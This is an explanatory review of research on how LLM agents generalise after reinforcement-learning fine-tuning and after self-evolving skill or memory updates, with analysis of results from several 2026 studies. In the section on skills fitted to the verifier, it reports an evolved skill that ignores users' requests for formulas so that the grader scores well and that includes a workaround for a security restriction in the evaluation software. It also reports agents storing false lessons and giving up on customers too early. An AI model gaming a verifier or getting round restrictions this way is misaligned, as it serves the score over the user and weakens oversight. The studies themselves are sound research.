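| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 14.1% | 5 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 38.3% | 6 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 21.9% | 8 |

The two best training environments have long descriptions and long tasks. WebShop has long pages but needs little planning, since the agent mostly goes through products until one matches. ALFWorld has more complicated tasks but short descriptions. The pattern may be because a model can do well on short descriptions by reacting to whatever they mention, while long ones force it to pick out what matters. Long tasks similarly give less reward for grabbing the nearest plausible object.

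The realism of a training environment did not predict how much it harmed performance elsewhere. ALFWorld simulates household chores and Sokoban is an abstract grid puzzle, yet Sokoban training did less harm. This was true even in ScienceWorld, which, like ALFWorld, has rooms, containers and objects to manipulate. The Sokoban-trained model scored 13.0% there and the ALFWorld-trained model 10.0%. Liu and colleagues describe this as stronger generalisation from Sokoban, but both scores are below the starting score of 18.0%, so Sokoban training only caused a smaller loss. Training on WebShop, which has low planning complexity, led to a slightly higher score than either, at 13.8%.

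Four environments are too few to establish what causes these differences. Neither property alone ranks the environments correctly. The rank correlation with the final ranking is 0.4 for characters and 0.6 for steps, and a random ordering would do at least that well about 38% and 21% of the time, respectively. Two properties combined can fit almost any ranking of four environments. Liu and colleagues call the evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

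The ranking also depends on the starting checkpoint. When training starts from the WebShop checkpoint, ALFWorld and Sokoban tie for first with a sum of 2 each, and WebShop has 4. ALFWorld is last in the table only because of its results from the imitation checkpoint.

The measures are crude. Every failure counts as 50 steps, so a harder environment automatically appears to need more planning. The order of the four environments by steps is exactly the reverse of their order by success before training, so the relevant property could be how hard the tasks were for this model. The character count depends partly on writing style. In Liu and colleagues' example, the Sokoban description lists the coordinates of every wall square at every step, including the 20 on the border. Drawing the same 6-by-6 board with one symbol per square would give the same information in 36 characters.

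Xi and colleagues' results offer a rough outside check. Averaged over their two model sizes, the held-out gain was 5.5 points after training in WebShop, 5.3 after SearchQA, 4.0 after ALFWorld, 3.0 after TextCraft and −0.9 after BabyAI. The higher gains from WebShop and SearchQA, where agents read product pages and search results, fit the idea that long observations help. The results fit the planning explanation less well, because SearchQA produced a larger gain than ALFWorld even though its agents had at most five turns per task during training, compared with thirty in ALFWorld. BabyAI was by far the easiest environment for the untrained models, so its poor result would fit an explanation based on difficulty. Liu and Sjoqvist, the Stanford students who tested the action-list explanation, also blamed BabyAI's short tasks. But these are again only five environments, and they differ in many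 other ways.

The quality of an environment may matter too. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes RIVER, a training recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. RIVER removes low-quality environments and improves the verifiers. It used fewer than 30% of the environments in an existing collection and still improved generalisation for several model families and harnesses. Because RIVER changes both the selection of environments and the scoring, the overall improvement does not show how much each contributed. It does suggest that the length of an environment's description or task is not enough to judge the environment by.

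### Testing whether larger gains cause larger losses

Training on ALFWorld produced the largest gains in the training environment, up to 60.6 points, and some of the largest losses elsewhere. The losses may come from how much the models learned about one environment, rather than from anything specific to ALFWorld.

Liu and colleagues tested this by doubling the Sokoban run from the imitation checkpoint to 300 steps, which raised the gain in Sokoban from 35.7 to about 68 points, more than the gain in ALFWorld. The model then scored 36.9% in WebShop, compared with 30.5% for the ALFWorld-trained model. But its score in ScienceWorld fell from 13.0% to 9.7%, slightly below the ALFWorld-trained model's 10.0%. With the gains roughly matched, Sokoban's advantage remained in WebShop but disappeared in ScienceWorld, the environment they use to illustrate it.

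When training started from the WebShop checkpoint, the longer run made little difference outside Sokoban. The score went from 20.5% to 19.2% on ALFWorld and from 15.0% to 15.8% on WebShop, while the gain in Sokoban nearly doubled. Most of the harm apparently happened in the first 150 steps.

Longer training in ScienceWorld reduced performance elsewhere more clearly. By 240 steps, the gain in ScienceWorld had doubled from 20.2 to 41.8 points, and the average loss in the other three environments had grown from 2.2 to 4.0 points. The amount learned in one environment therefore seems to explain some, but not all, of the loss in the others. Comparing gains across environments is also approximate, because a 60-point gain in Sokoban may not change the model as much as a 60-point gain in ALFWorld.

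### Adding irrelevant text to observations

A correlation across four environments can't show that richer observations improve transfer, so Liu and colleagues changed the observations directly. They added text irrelevant to the goal and left the tasks, actions and scoring unchanged. In ALFWorld they inserted sentences about invented objects, such as a rusty pan or a dusty jar, at random places in the description. In WebShop they added advertisements and unsuitable products. In Sokoban they listed objects outside the grid, such as a broken crate, and labeled them unreachable.

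Liu and colleagues added this text to every attempt when training started from the WebShop checkpoint, and to a random half of the attempts when it started from the imitation checkpoint. In the WebShop runs, they added about 25 sentences to each ALFWorld observation. They say that too little text may have no effect and too much makes the tasks hard to learn. They suggest increasing the amount until success in the training environment starts to drop.

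The table gives success rates in percent after training with the original observations and after training with the added text.

| Start | Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop checkpoint | ALFWorld | – | 15.2 → 23.8 | 14.0 → 11.2 | – |
| | WebShop | 10.8 → 17.8 | – | 12.8 → 11.0 | – |
| | Sokoban | 20.5 → 21.2 | 15.0 → 24.8 | – | – |
| Imitation checkpoint | ALFWorld | – | 30.5 → 30.3 | 9.8 → 11.0 | 10.0 → 12.5 |
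| | WebShop | 17.0 → 25.8 | – | 9.0 → 11.8 | 13.8 → 15.5 |
| | Sokoban | 20.0 → 20.8 | 34.0 → 37.0 | – | 13.0 → 13.0 |

The added text raised 11 of the 15 scores, lowered three and left one unchanged, for an average gain of 2.8 points. Performance in the training environments stayed about the same, and the largest drop was 4 points in ALFWorld. But the method reduced the losses more often than it removed them. Only one of the 15 scores, the 25.8% in ALFWorld after WebShop training, is higher than the same checkpoint's score before training.

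Liu and colleagues also report the improvements as percentages. They total a model's held-out scores with the extra text and without it, then divide the difference by the total without it. For the imitation checkpoint, they report improvements of 7.0%, 33.4% and 5.7% after training in ALFWorld, WebShop and Sokoban, and the scores in the table give the same values. For the WebShop checkpoint, they report 32.6%, 35.5% and 42.5%, but applying their formula to their scores gives smaller improvements of 19.9%, 22.0% and 29.6%.

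The researchers conclude that the experiment confirms that state information richness plays a causal role. The experiment is good evidence that adding this kind of text helps, but it doesn't show why. The added text differs from one observation to the next, so it increases variety as well as length. A model that sees random distractions must learn to ignore them, and this could help in a new environment even if long descriptions have no benefit of their own. Adding an equally long passage that never changes would separate the two explanations.

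The improvements also fit the richness account poorly. If ALFWorld is a bad training environment because its descriptions are short, extra text should help most there. From the WebShop checkpoint, ALFWorld training improved by an average of 2.9 points per test, while Sokoban training, which already had the longest descriptions, improved by 5.3. From the imitation checkpoint, ALFWorld training improved least of the three, by 1.2 points.

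### Warm-up by imitation

Before RL, developers often train a model to imitate recorded attempts, a step called supervised warm-up. Only one of the two checkpoints had this warm-up, so they allow a rough comparison of models with and without it. The warm-up data covered ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld but not Sokoban.

The warm-up reduced later losses in the environments it covered. Training on Sokoban cut the WebShop checkpoint's success rate on WebShop from 34.4% to 15.0% (a relative loss of 56%) and the imitation checkpoint's from 38.3% to 34.0% (11%). Training on WebShop cut their ALFWorld scores by 58% and 22%, respectively. The ALFWorld and WebShop attempts in the warm-up data came from the WebShop checkpoint, and Liu and colleagues did not remove the failed ones. Seeing how an environment responds may therefore be enough to protect a model's performance there.

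In Sokoban, which the warm-up data left out, the effect was the opposite. The WebShop checkpoint rose slightly from 12.5% to 14.0% after ALFWorld training and to 12.8% after WebShop training, while the imitation checkpoint fell from 14.1% to 9.8% and 9.0%, respectively. Warm-up may protect performance in the environments it includes but make a model more fragile in others. The evidence for greater fragility is two results in one environment, where scores were already low.

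One published comparison of WebShop performance after ALFWorld training needs correcting. The paper's warm-up table lists 10.8% and 17.8% for the two checkpoints, but its main results list 15.2% and 30.5%. With the main results, the losses are 56% without warm-up and 20% with it, so the conclusion that warm-up reduces the loss still holds. A more basic problem is that only the WebShop checkpoint had RL in WebShop, so the checkpoints differ in more than warm-up.

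### Reasoning before each action

In the experiments described so far, the model wrote out its reasoning before each action. Liu and colleagues also trained and tested models that acted without this step. Removing it did little harm to performance in the training environment and sometimes improved it. The model trained in ALFWorld from the WebShop checkpoint succeeded in 73.0% of ALFWorld attempts with reasoning and 77.0% without it.

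After ALFWorld training from the imitation checkpoint, the model scored 30.5% in WebShop with reasoning and 1.0% without it. Someone who looked only at ALFWorld performance would have had no reason to keep the reasoning, and might have dropped it to save time.

Liu and colleagues think that a model that acts without reasoning first learns patterns that work only in the training environment, and that writing out its reasoning makes it less likely to rely on such shortcuts. Their results fit this explanation, but some of the gap could come from turning off reasoning itself. A model that has to choose a product in a web shop without thinking might do worse even before any RL. The reasoning also need not be very good. In one Sokoban example from the paper, the model correctly places itself at row 4, column 3 and the box directly above it at row 3, column 3, but then decides to push the box by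 moving right, where there is a wall.

### Why two similar studies disagree

Xi and colleagues found small average gains of a little over 3 points in environments where their models had not trained, while Liu and colleagues found losses almost everywhere. Both studies used GRPO and included ALFWorld and WebShop, so some of their results can be compared.

| | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 8B, WebShop checkpoint | Llama 8B, imitation checkpoint |
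|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop score, before and after ALFWorld training | 15.3 → 21.9 | 28.6 → 34.3 | 34.4 → 15.2 | 38.3 → 30.5 |
| ALFWorld score, before and after WebShop training | 13.2 → 23.1 | 26.6 → 24.1 | 25.8 → 10.8 | 21.9 → 17.0 |

The studies disagree even on the pairs of environments they share, so the choice of environments can't fully explain their different results. It could still affect the averages. Xi and colleagues used five environments, three of which do not appear in the other study. In two of those three, TextCraft and BabyAI, they found that models improved after training in almost any environment.

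The models' starting points are a more promising explanation. Xi and colleagues began with Qwen models with no special preparation for these tasks. Almost any RL may improve such a model, as coin-flip rewards did in the study by Che and colleagues. The Llama checkpoints had already received some agent training, so they had less of this general improvement left to gain and more specific skill to lose.

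Another result from Xi and colleagues complicates this account. When they took a 7B model fully trained in WebShop and trained it further in ALFWorld, its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.0. Further training in each of the other three environments lowered the score by at most 1.4 points. Evidently, a model does not always easily lose what it learned in WebShop. The WebShop checkpoint discussed earlier had only 20 steps of practice, which may have left its skill more fragile, or Llama may forget more easily than Qwen under this kind of training.

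The studies also scored WebShop differently. Xi and colleagues gave partial credit for a partly suitable purchase, while Liu and colleagues counted only complete success. A model that learns to finish its purchases but often gets a detail wrong would score higher under the first method but not the second.

The prompts also differed. Liu and colleagues' prompts list the permitted actions, or templates for them, at every step in all four environments. Dependence on such lists therefore can't explain why training in one of these environments lowers performance in another, though it was Xi and colleagues' explanation for the harm from BabyAI training.

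No experiment has isolated any of these differences. The conference version of *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, by Xi and colleagues, describes transfer to unseen environments as "unstable", where the earlier version called it "weaker". "Unstable" better describes the two sets of results together. A direct test would train both Qwen and Llama in ALFWorld, each with and without 20 earlier steps in WebShop, and score all four models in WebShop by the same method.

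## How stored memories and skills become tied to past tasks

An agent's stored memories and skills can tie it to its training tasks even if its weights never change. These memories and skills are readable, so researchers have traced how a fix for one task becomes a rule for every task.

### The update loop and its checks

Piao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, describe many of these systems with a single loop. The agent, whose backbone is frozen, attempts some training tasks with its current skill, s(t). The system collects feedback F(t), such as the logs of failed attempts. An editor E, which can be the same language model with different instructions, writes a candidate s′ = E(s(t), F(t)). A check then determines which version survives:

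s(t+1) = s′ if s′ passes the check, otherwise s(t+1) = s(t)

After the last round, the system chooses a final skill and freezes it. The agent attempts the test tasks only after this, so their results can't influence the skill.

Methods differ mainly in what makes the edits and how those edits are checked. SkillOpt edits one document and keeps an edit only if it raises the score on separate validation tasks. SkillGen compares successful attempts with failed ones, and weighs the tasks that a revision fixes against those it breaks. Trace2Skill drafts lessons from many attempts in parallel, then merges them and removes duplicates and conflicts. ReasoningBank adds its lessons to a growing memory.

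The editor revises a skill to fix the failures it is shown, but the revised skill applies to every later task. A validation set can catch revisions that cause failures on other tasks from the same collection.

### Training gain, test gain and retention

Let a_train(s) and a_test(s) be the shares of training and test tasks that the agent solves with skill s, and let ∅ stand for no skill. Piao and colleagues define three quantities in percentage points:

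training gain = 100 × [a_train(s) − a_train(∅)]

test gain = 100 × [a_test(s) − a_test(∅)]

retention = test gain − training gain

For a skill that improved in training, retention of zero or more means the whole gain carried over. If retention is negative but the test gain is positive, part of the gain carried over, and if the test gain is zero or negative, none of it did.

Scores without a skill are needed for comparison because the test tasks may be harder than the training tasks. On SpreadsheetBench, a collection of spreadsheet-editing tasks, an agent using a skill produced by EvoSkill solved 60% of the training tasks and 30% of the test tasks. Without the skill, it solved 42.5% of the training tasks and 27.5% of the test tasks, so half of the 30-point drop came from the difference in tasks. The skill added 17.5 points in training and 2.5 in testing, giving a retention (test gain minus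 training gain) of −15 points.

The table gives SpreadsheetBench results for the six methods that Piao and colleagues compared, calculated from their scores. "One-shot" is a skill that the model wrote once and never revised.

| Method | Training gain | Test gain | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | +10.0 | +5.0 | −5.0 |
| SkillGen | +12.5 | +5.0 | −7.5 |
| Trace2Skill | +12.5 | +10.0 | −2.5 |
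| SkillOpt | +25.0 | +12.5 | −12.5 |
| EvoSkill | +17.5 | +2.5 | −15.0 |
| GEPA | +5.0 | −7.5 | −12.5 |

Retention measures how much the training score exaggerates a skill's value, so anyone choosing a skill also needs to know how much it improves results on the test tasks. SkillOpt and GEPA have the same retention, but SkillOpt's skill helped the most on those tasks, while GEPA's made the agent perform worse than it did with no skill.

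The one-shot skill also lost half of its gain, although no loop had revised it, so repeated editing can't be the only reason gains shrink. A skill may help less on harder tasks, and subtracting the no-skill scores does not correct for that.

### Six methods on six benchmarks

Piao and colleagues gave every method the same backbone (Qwen3-Coder-480B), agent and tasks, and at most 20 rounds. Besides SpreadsheetBench, they used SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in code repositories), HealthBench (answering clinicians' questions), SciVisAgentBench (making scientific visualisations) and two sets of programming tasks in the statistical language R. The Clinical set uses clinical-trial data, and the Omics set covers bioinformatics. These two sets have different test tasks but share one training run.

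Six methods, each run on six benchmarks, produced 36 final skills, of which 21 improved the agent's performance on the training tasks. The whole gain carried over to the test tasks for five of those 21 skills, part of it for 13, and none of it for three. With ten of the 36 skills, the agent did worse on the test tasks than it did with no skill.

The difference between keeping all of a gain and keeping part of it is often small. Of the five skills that kept everything, four did so by 0.1 to 0.4 points. The fifth, EvoSkill's skill for the Clinical tasks, gained one task out of 40 in training (+2.5 points) and one out of 17 in the test (+5.9 points). Of the 13 that kept part, three fell short by the equivalent of one task in 40, three by 2 points or less, and seven by at least 5 points. Some loss is also expected because the count includes only skills that improved in training, and part of that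 improvement may be due to luck on those particular tasks.

The losses differ between benchmarks. On three of them, all six methods improved their training scores. The average gain fell from 13.8 points in training to 4.6 in the test on SpreadsheetBench, from 7.5 to 3.3 on SWE-bench, and only from 7.2 to 6.7 on HealthBench. Unfamiliar test tasks don't explain this order, because SpreadsheetBench has the same types of operation in training and testing, while SWE-bench tests on new repositories and HealthBench on medical specialties absent from training. Advice about finding evidence and answering a clinician may apply to any specialty, whereas spreadsheet skills can easily end up including column names from the training tasks. Piao and colleagues consider six benchmarks too few to settle the question.

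*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) cites earlier studies in which evolved harnesses memorised their training tasks and gains shrank or vanished on new ones. *DarwinX* (2026) reports a case where some of the gain carried over to new tasks. Its harness evolved on 94 computer-terminal tasks and was then frozen. On 41 held-out tasks, it solved 28 with Claude Opus 4.8, an improvement of three, and it also improved by three with GPT-5.5. Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, solved 27 of the same tasks with Opus 4.8. These differences are small, given that each task was attempted only once.

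### How a narrow fix becomes a general rule

Piao and colleagues read the overfitted skills and found that fixes for single training tasks had been written as rules for every task. One skill required particular column names and an output file. Another imposed a checklist on every task, with no indication of when it applied. Nobody has counted how often this happens.

The training score can reveal little about how an edit will affect the test score. SkillOpt proposed two edits in one run on the R tasks that show this. In round 2, it added general checks, such as whether all required files exist and whether tables have the right number of rows and columns. The training score rose by 2.5 points and the test score by 10. In round 9, it changed an instruction from creating summary files when required to always creating them. The training score rose by 5 points, but the test score fell by 5.

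Each set had 40 tasks. After the first edit, the agent solved one more training task and four more test tasks. After the second, it solved two more training tasks but two fewer test tasks, so the edit with the larger training gain made test results worse. If the failed tasks in a batch all needed a summary file, their feedback would contain no reason to keep the words "when required".

Both changes are measured against the skill just before the edit, not against an agent with no skill. The helpful edit improved a skill, but the agent did worse with the final version of that skill than with none. With SkillOpt's final skill from this benchmark, the agent solved 15% of the training tasks and 17 of the 40 test tasks, compared with 42.5% and 20 without a skill.

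Piao and colleagues also tested whether an AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, could recognise poor skills from their text alone. The judge rated each skill on five questions, with the most weight on whether the skill describes a reusable procedure or hard-codes details of specific tasks. In 108 of 126 pairs of finished skills (86%), the judge gave the higher rating to the skill with the higher test score. Both skills in each pair came from the same benchmark. Ten of the other 18 pairs had tied test scores.

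That figure probably overstates the judge's accuracy. The seven texts compared on each benchmark included the guide behind Piao and colleagues' method, which writes a new skill for every task and had the best test score on all six benchmarks. On SpreadsheetBench, the judge gave this guide 92 points and the ordinary skills 64 to 82, so it got all six pairs involving the guide right. It got 13 of the 21 pairs right overall, so it was correct on seven of the 15 pairs of ordinary skills, one of them a tie, which is about what guessing would achieve.

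The judge predicted the effects of single edits poorly. For each of 45 edits, it estimated the chance that the edit would repair a validation task and subtracted twice the chance that it would break one. The rank correlation between this difference and the real change in test score was 0.39 on SpreadsheetBench and about zero on the R tasks. Noise may partly explain the weak correlations, since a single edit often changes the outcome of only a few tasks.

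The judge predicted that both SkillOpt edits above would do harm. The edit that helped also listed summary.csv among the required files, which may have looked like a detail from one task. Piao and colleagues recommend running an edit before keeping it, and using a judge only as a quick way to rank finished skills.

### Learning only from failures

In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that start with nothing stored and learn only from failed attempts. They used three update methods: ReasoningBank, SkillOpt and Evo-Harness. Evo-Harness turns lessons into general strategies and procedures for recurring types of task. The agents worked in four environments: ALFWorld, WebShop, τ²-Bench and WebArena. In τ²-Bench, the agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. WebArena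 is a set of working websites.

For each backbone, the researchers chose tasks that it had failed in three out of three preliminary attempts. The agent then went through these tasks once, in sequence. Let S(t) be everything stored after task t, τ(t) the log of the attempt and U the update method:

S(t) = S(t−1) after a success

S(t) = U(S(t−1), τ(t)) after a failure

The agent and the updater saw only what the environment displayed, such as error messages, and received no score, verdict or correct answer. The process did use some outside judgement, because the experimenters picked out the failures with the verifier, and SkillOpt's validation check still used scores that the agent couldn't see.

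The researchers measured recovery and a held-out score. Recovery is the share of failed tasks that the agent solves when it retries them right after the update those failures led to. The held-out score comes from separate tasks, with the stored material frozen.

With ReasoningBank on WebArena, agents recovered only 3.5% to 15.4% of their failures, depending on the backbone model and the site, and most ended at or below their initial score on held-out tasks. On a forum site with 27 held-out tasks, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B recovered 11.1% of its failures, but its held-out successes fell from 15 to 13. Those of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, fell from 7 to 2.

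Results on WebShop varied more. GPT-5.6 Sol with Evo-Harness fell from 31.1 to 23.8, while Qwen3.5-27B with SkillOpt rose from 21.6 to 32.2. A much longer sequence of 800 ALFWorld tasks brought no sustained improvement on held-out tasks.

Zhao and colleagues call this the repair–generalisation gap. It arises partly because a retry is an easy test of learning. The agent may have a note about the task it is retrying, such as the statue's location on shelf 1, that can solve that task without helping with any other.

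Luck can also produce some recovery. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task has about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of failing it four times in a row, three times in the preliminary attempts and once in the sequence. It would then solve 10% of such tasks on a retry without having learned anything. Recovery rates of 3.5% to 15.4% are therefore weak evidence of learning without a comparison to plain retries.

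### Four kinds of faulty lesson

To find out why the lessons transferred so badly, Zhao and colleagues hired three annotators to compare failed attempts with the agent's explanations and the lessons it stored. They identified four faults, and a single update could have several. The table gives the percentage of reviewed ALFWorld updates with each fault.

| Fault | ReasoningBank, Qwen3.5-27B | Evo-Harness, Qwen3.5-27B | Evo-Harness, GPT-5.6 Sol |
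|---|---|---|---|
| False success | 41.3 | 29.9 | 21.2 |
| Misattribution | 46.5 | 38.6 | 31.0 |
| Distortion | 32.6 | 31.5 | 25.7 |
| Harmful guidance | 35.5 | 36.2 | 23.9 |

In a false success, an agent credits something that contributed to its failure. One ALFWorld agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It used 20 of its 30 steps checking all ten drawers, then found the statue on the first shelf. It left the statue there while it searched for the lamp, and ran out of steps. The agent stored advice to finish searching one type of container before starting on another, and cited its own search as a success.

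Misattribution occurs when an agent overlooks the real cause of a failure or invents a false one. For example, an agent had to open a shop's "Cabinets, Racks & Shelves" page but opened "Racks, Shelves & Drawers" and accepted it as close enough. It then stored the lesson to confirm the category from labels and filters on the page, even though it had already read those labels and they had correctly shown a different category.

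Sometimes the agent's explanation is right and the stored lesson distorts it. In WebShop, an agent on a page of search results must click a "Back to Search" button before searching again. One agent understood this, then stored a rule to click the button on every results page. An agent that obeyed the rule could never open a product. SkillOpt made the same mistake when it changed "when required" to "always".

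Harmful guidance is an unsupported conclusion stored as an instruction. After a failed telephone-support case, an agent stored a rule to transfer the customer to a human if three explanations did not work. It cited this rule in two later cases and gave up while there were still repairs to try. In one of them, the agent had itself confused the customer by presenting the names of internal diagnostic tools as menu items. Zhao and colleagues did not rerun these cases without the rule, so they cannot rule out that the agent would have failed anyway.

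Error rates varied with the environment as well as the method. On τ²-Bench, 53.2% of ReasoningBank's updates with Qwen3.5-27B involved misattribution. With the same method, GPT-5.6 Sol usually made fewer errors than Qwen, but on τ²-Bench it had more false successes (31.7% versus 27.9%).

### Correct lessons that don't transfer

To test whether faulty lessons were the whole problem, Zhao and colleagues kept only the memory entries and harness changes that people had verified as correct. They used Qwen3.5-27B with ReasoningBank in two environments and GPT-5.6 Sol with Evo-Harness in three.

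Recovery improved modestly in all five cases, but in four of them the final held-out score was no higher than with nothing stored. The researchers found that the correct lessons were still tied to specific steps and conditions of the tasks they came from. A lesson can accurately describe one task and be useless in another, so checking lessons for accuracy does not make them general.

### Adding successes, verifier feedback or more interaction

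Zhao and colleagues then relaxed the restrictions one at a time, using Qwen3.5-27B. In the success condition, the agent worked on tasks it had solved in all three preliminary attempts and learned only from successes. In the mixed condition, it worked on randomly chosen tasks and learned from both successes and failures. It received no verdicts in either condition. Two further conditions still used only failures but added information. In one, the agent and updater received the verifier's verdict and diagnosis, including the expected actions where available. In the other, the agent could continue for ten more turns after a failure to investigate what had gone wrong.

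Learning from successes improved held-out performance the most, giving the highest final score on all four WebArena sites and, with SkillOpt, on WebShop. The mixed condition also helped, but generally less. Verifier feedback and further interaction gave smaller improvements over failures alone, and allowing 20 extra turns instead of five helped only modestly. The agent could use whatever it learned in those turns, even if it eventually solved the task.

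Zhao and colleagues suggest that a successful attempt shows how actions fit together into a complete procedure, while a failure shows only what went wrong. This is plausible, but the comparison varied the tasks as well as the outcomes. The agent learned from successes on tasks it always solved and from failures on tasks it always failed, and lessons from unusually hard tasks may apply to few others. The mixed condition weakens this objection somewhat, because it led to worse results than successes alone even though its randomly chosen tasks were probably the most like the held-out ones.

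### Why another study favoured failures

*Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. The researchers showed the editor only successes, only failures, or both, and kept the rest of the procedure the same. They tested three models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4-Pro) on five benchmarks, which gave 14 settings because one combination would not run. Four of the benchmarks consist of questions (quiz-style clues, US Treasury documents, recent mathematics papers and scanned pages), and the fifth is SpreadsheetBench.

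Each run lasted up to ten rounds. In each round, the agent attempted about 40 training tasks and the editor made at most four edits. The edited skill replaced the current one unless the validation score fell. For each setting, Liu, Su and colleagues then selected the skill with the best validation score from the three runs, or kept the starting skill if none scored higher.

| Feedback shown to the editor | Settings where it produced the selected skill | Settings with a better validation score | Settings with a better test score |
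|---|---|---|---|
| Successes and failures | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Failures only | 2 | 11 | 9 |
| Successes only | 0 | 6 | 5 |

In the remaining three settings, they kept the starting skill. Success-only feedback never gave the best result, but with Gemini on the mathematics benchmark it still raised the test score from 41.5% to 61.3%, compared with 56.6% for failures alone and 64.2% for both together.

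The choice of tasks may explain part of the disagreement with Zhao and colleagues, who guaranteed plenty of successes by picking tasks that the agent reliably solved. Liu, Su and colleagues used the same tasks in all three conditions and hid some of the results, so an agent that did badly had few successes to learn from. In one round on the mathematics benchmark, the editor received only eight successes from DeepSeek. From these, it inferred that the agent should favour the strongest statement and answer with the full text of an option instead of its letter. The edit lowered the validation score from 40% to 11.4%, so the check rejected it.

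The failure records in the two studies also contained different information. In the main experiment of Zhao and colleagues, the updater had to work out unaided what had gone wrong. Liu, Su and colleagues attached the verifier's diagnosis to each failure, where possible with the expected result beside the actual one. On SpreadsheetBench, the agent often wrote formulas as text, and the verifier found no values in those cells. The failure records showed this, and the editor told the agent to write computed values, reopen the saved file and check the cells. GPT-5.5's test score rose from 50.2% to 85.8%. In its run using only successes, the skill never improved on the starting version. Better information can't fully explain the difference between the studies, though, because failures with verifier feedback still helped less than successes in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues.

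Liu, Su and colleagues selected one winner per setting, so a type of feedback could help in many settings and never be chosen. Small differences in validation scores are also unreliable. One unchanged skill, tested eight times on the same 49 tasks, scored between 71.4% and 83.7%. The validation check used by Liu, Su and colleagues filtered out most bad edits, with only 55 of 388 candidates setting a new best score. ReasoningBank has no comparable filter, so misread failures stay in its memory, which would make learning from failures look worse in the study by Zhao and colleagues. But SkillOpt has such a filter, and the agents in that study still gained little from failures in most cases when using it.

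The studies share one environment that requires long sequences of actions, ALFWorld. Liu, Su and colleagues tested it separately with GPT-5.5, and the selected skill came from success-only feedback. The agent solved 121 of 140 validation tasks with this skill, compared with 120 with the skill from mixed feedback. It solved 120 of 134 test tasks, compared with 117 with the starting skill. It solved 119 in a second run with the starting skill, so the improvement may be chance. The result agrees with that of Zhao and colleagues but is only weak evidence for it.

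When Liu, Su and colleagues tested more models on the quiz-style questions, success-only feedback also worked best for two of eight, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5-Plus. In both cases, the successful attempts shared a short answer format that applied to every question.

The two sets of results are compatible if failures are most useful when a diagnosis reveals a hidden requirement, and successes are most useful when the agent needs a procedure to copy. Neither study tested this directly. A direct test would need to compare feedback from failures and successes on the same tasks and with the same selection rule, with and without diagnoses, in both types of environment.

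### Skills fitted to the verifier

A skill can also do very well on held-out tasks because it suits the environment those tasks share. In the study by Liu, Su and colleagues, Gemini's selected spreadsheet skill raised the test score from 42.0% to 79.7%. It instructs the agent to write fixed values even when the user asks for an Excel formula, because the verifier can't read a formula's result unless it has been calculated. It also includes a workaround, marked critical, for a security restriction in the evaluation software.

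Both instructions help on any workbook in the benchmark. But a person who asks for a formula usually wants a cell that updates when the inputs change. Huang and colleagues' verifier recalculates formulas before it compares cells, so training with it would not have led the agent to avoid them. Retention can't reveal this kind of bias, because the same verifier scores both the training tasks and the held-out ones.

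## How learned skills fail when the environment changes

A skill can fit the environment where it was learned so closely that tests there overstate how useful it is elsewhere. Testing the agent in a different environment exposes this problem, but measuring how much of the drop in performance is due to the skill requires also testing the agent without it in both environments.

Let a(s, E) be the success rate with skill s in environment E, let E′ be the changed environment, and let ∅ stand for no skill. The loss that comes with the skill is

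[a(s, E) − a(s, E′)] − [a(∅, E) − a(∅, E′)]

The second bracket is the loss from the environmental change alone. If the whole expression is positive, the skill helps less than it did before the change. If a(s, E′) is also below a(∅, E′), the result is negative transfer. Many studies report only some of the four success rates, which limits what can be concluded about bias from their results.

### Websites that look or behave differently

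*SkillShift-Bench* tests web skills on GitLab (a platform for software projects), WordPress (a publishing system) and the administration pages of Magento (online shop software). It has 355 tasks and uses DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Four methods learn skills on an old version of each site. AWM writes workflows as text and puts them in the prompt, ASI saves Python programs, SkillWeaver explores the site and writes browser functions, and WALT turns the site's own features into callable tools.

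The researchers then changed the sites in three ways. For the version change, they upgraded GitLab from 12.0.0 to 16.0.6 and Magento from 1.9.3 to 2.4.6, and gave WordPress a different theme. The projects, orders and posts stayed the same, but the menus, forms and page layouts changed.

A script changes the appearance of each page after it loads by altering fonts, spacing, contrast and button styles. It also edits the page's underlying code by removing or altering the labels that programs use to find an element, adding meaningless labels and replacing some tags. A full-screen pop-up changes the conditions of execution by blocking every click until the agent dismisses it. The pop-up does not return after that. The researchers checked by hand that every task was still solvable under each condition.

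The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the four methods.

| Website | No further change | Altered appearance | Pop-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, where the agents learned | 46.4 | 41.1 | 22.0 |
| New version | 35.5 | 29.4 | 15.4 |

Pooling the two versions gives 40.97% with no further change, 35.23% with the altered appearance and 18.69% with the pop-up.

A stored web procedure finds a control on the page, acts on it and moves to the next step. This can break when the site changes. GPT-5 mini with ASI's skills solved some Magento tasks before a change but failed them afterward. One task asked for the total payment of the last five completed orders. On the old version, the agent opened the list of orders and found the right total in five steps. The page had moved in the new version, and the agent went straight to reporting and gave an outdated figure without finding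 the list.

Another task was to find the number of the newest pending order. The agent had two learned programs for this, one that opened the orders page and one that filtered orders by status. After the appearance changed, the page element that the filter program treated as a drop-down menu was a table header. The program tried to select an option from it, got an error and tried again until the agent ran out of steps.

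A pop-up blocked an agent's search for reviews containing the word "decent", a task that normally took three or four steps. The agent's clicks on the reviews link timed out, and so did its attempt to go to the page directly. It noticed that something was wrong and asked whether it could proceed, but never closed the pop-up.

The way the runs ended fits these examples. The agent ran out of steps in 26 of the 29 tasks it lost to the pop-up and in 9 of the 10 it lost to the altered appearance. It ran out of steps in only 6 of the 13 tasks it lost to the new version, and the other 7 runs ended early with a wrong answer.

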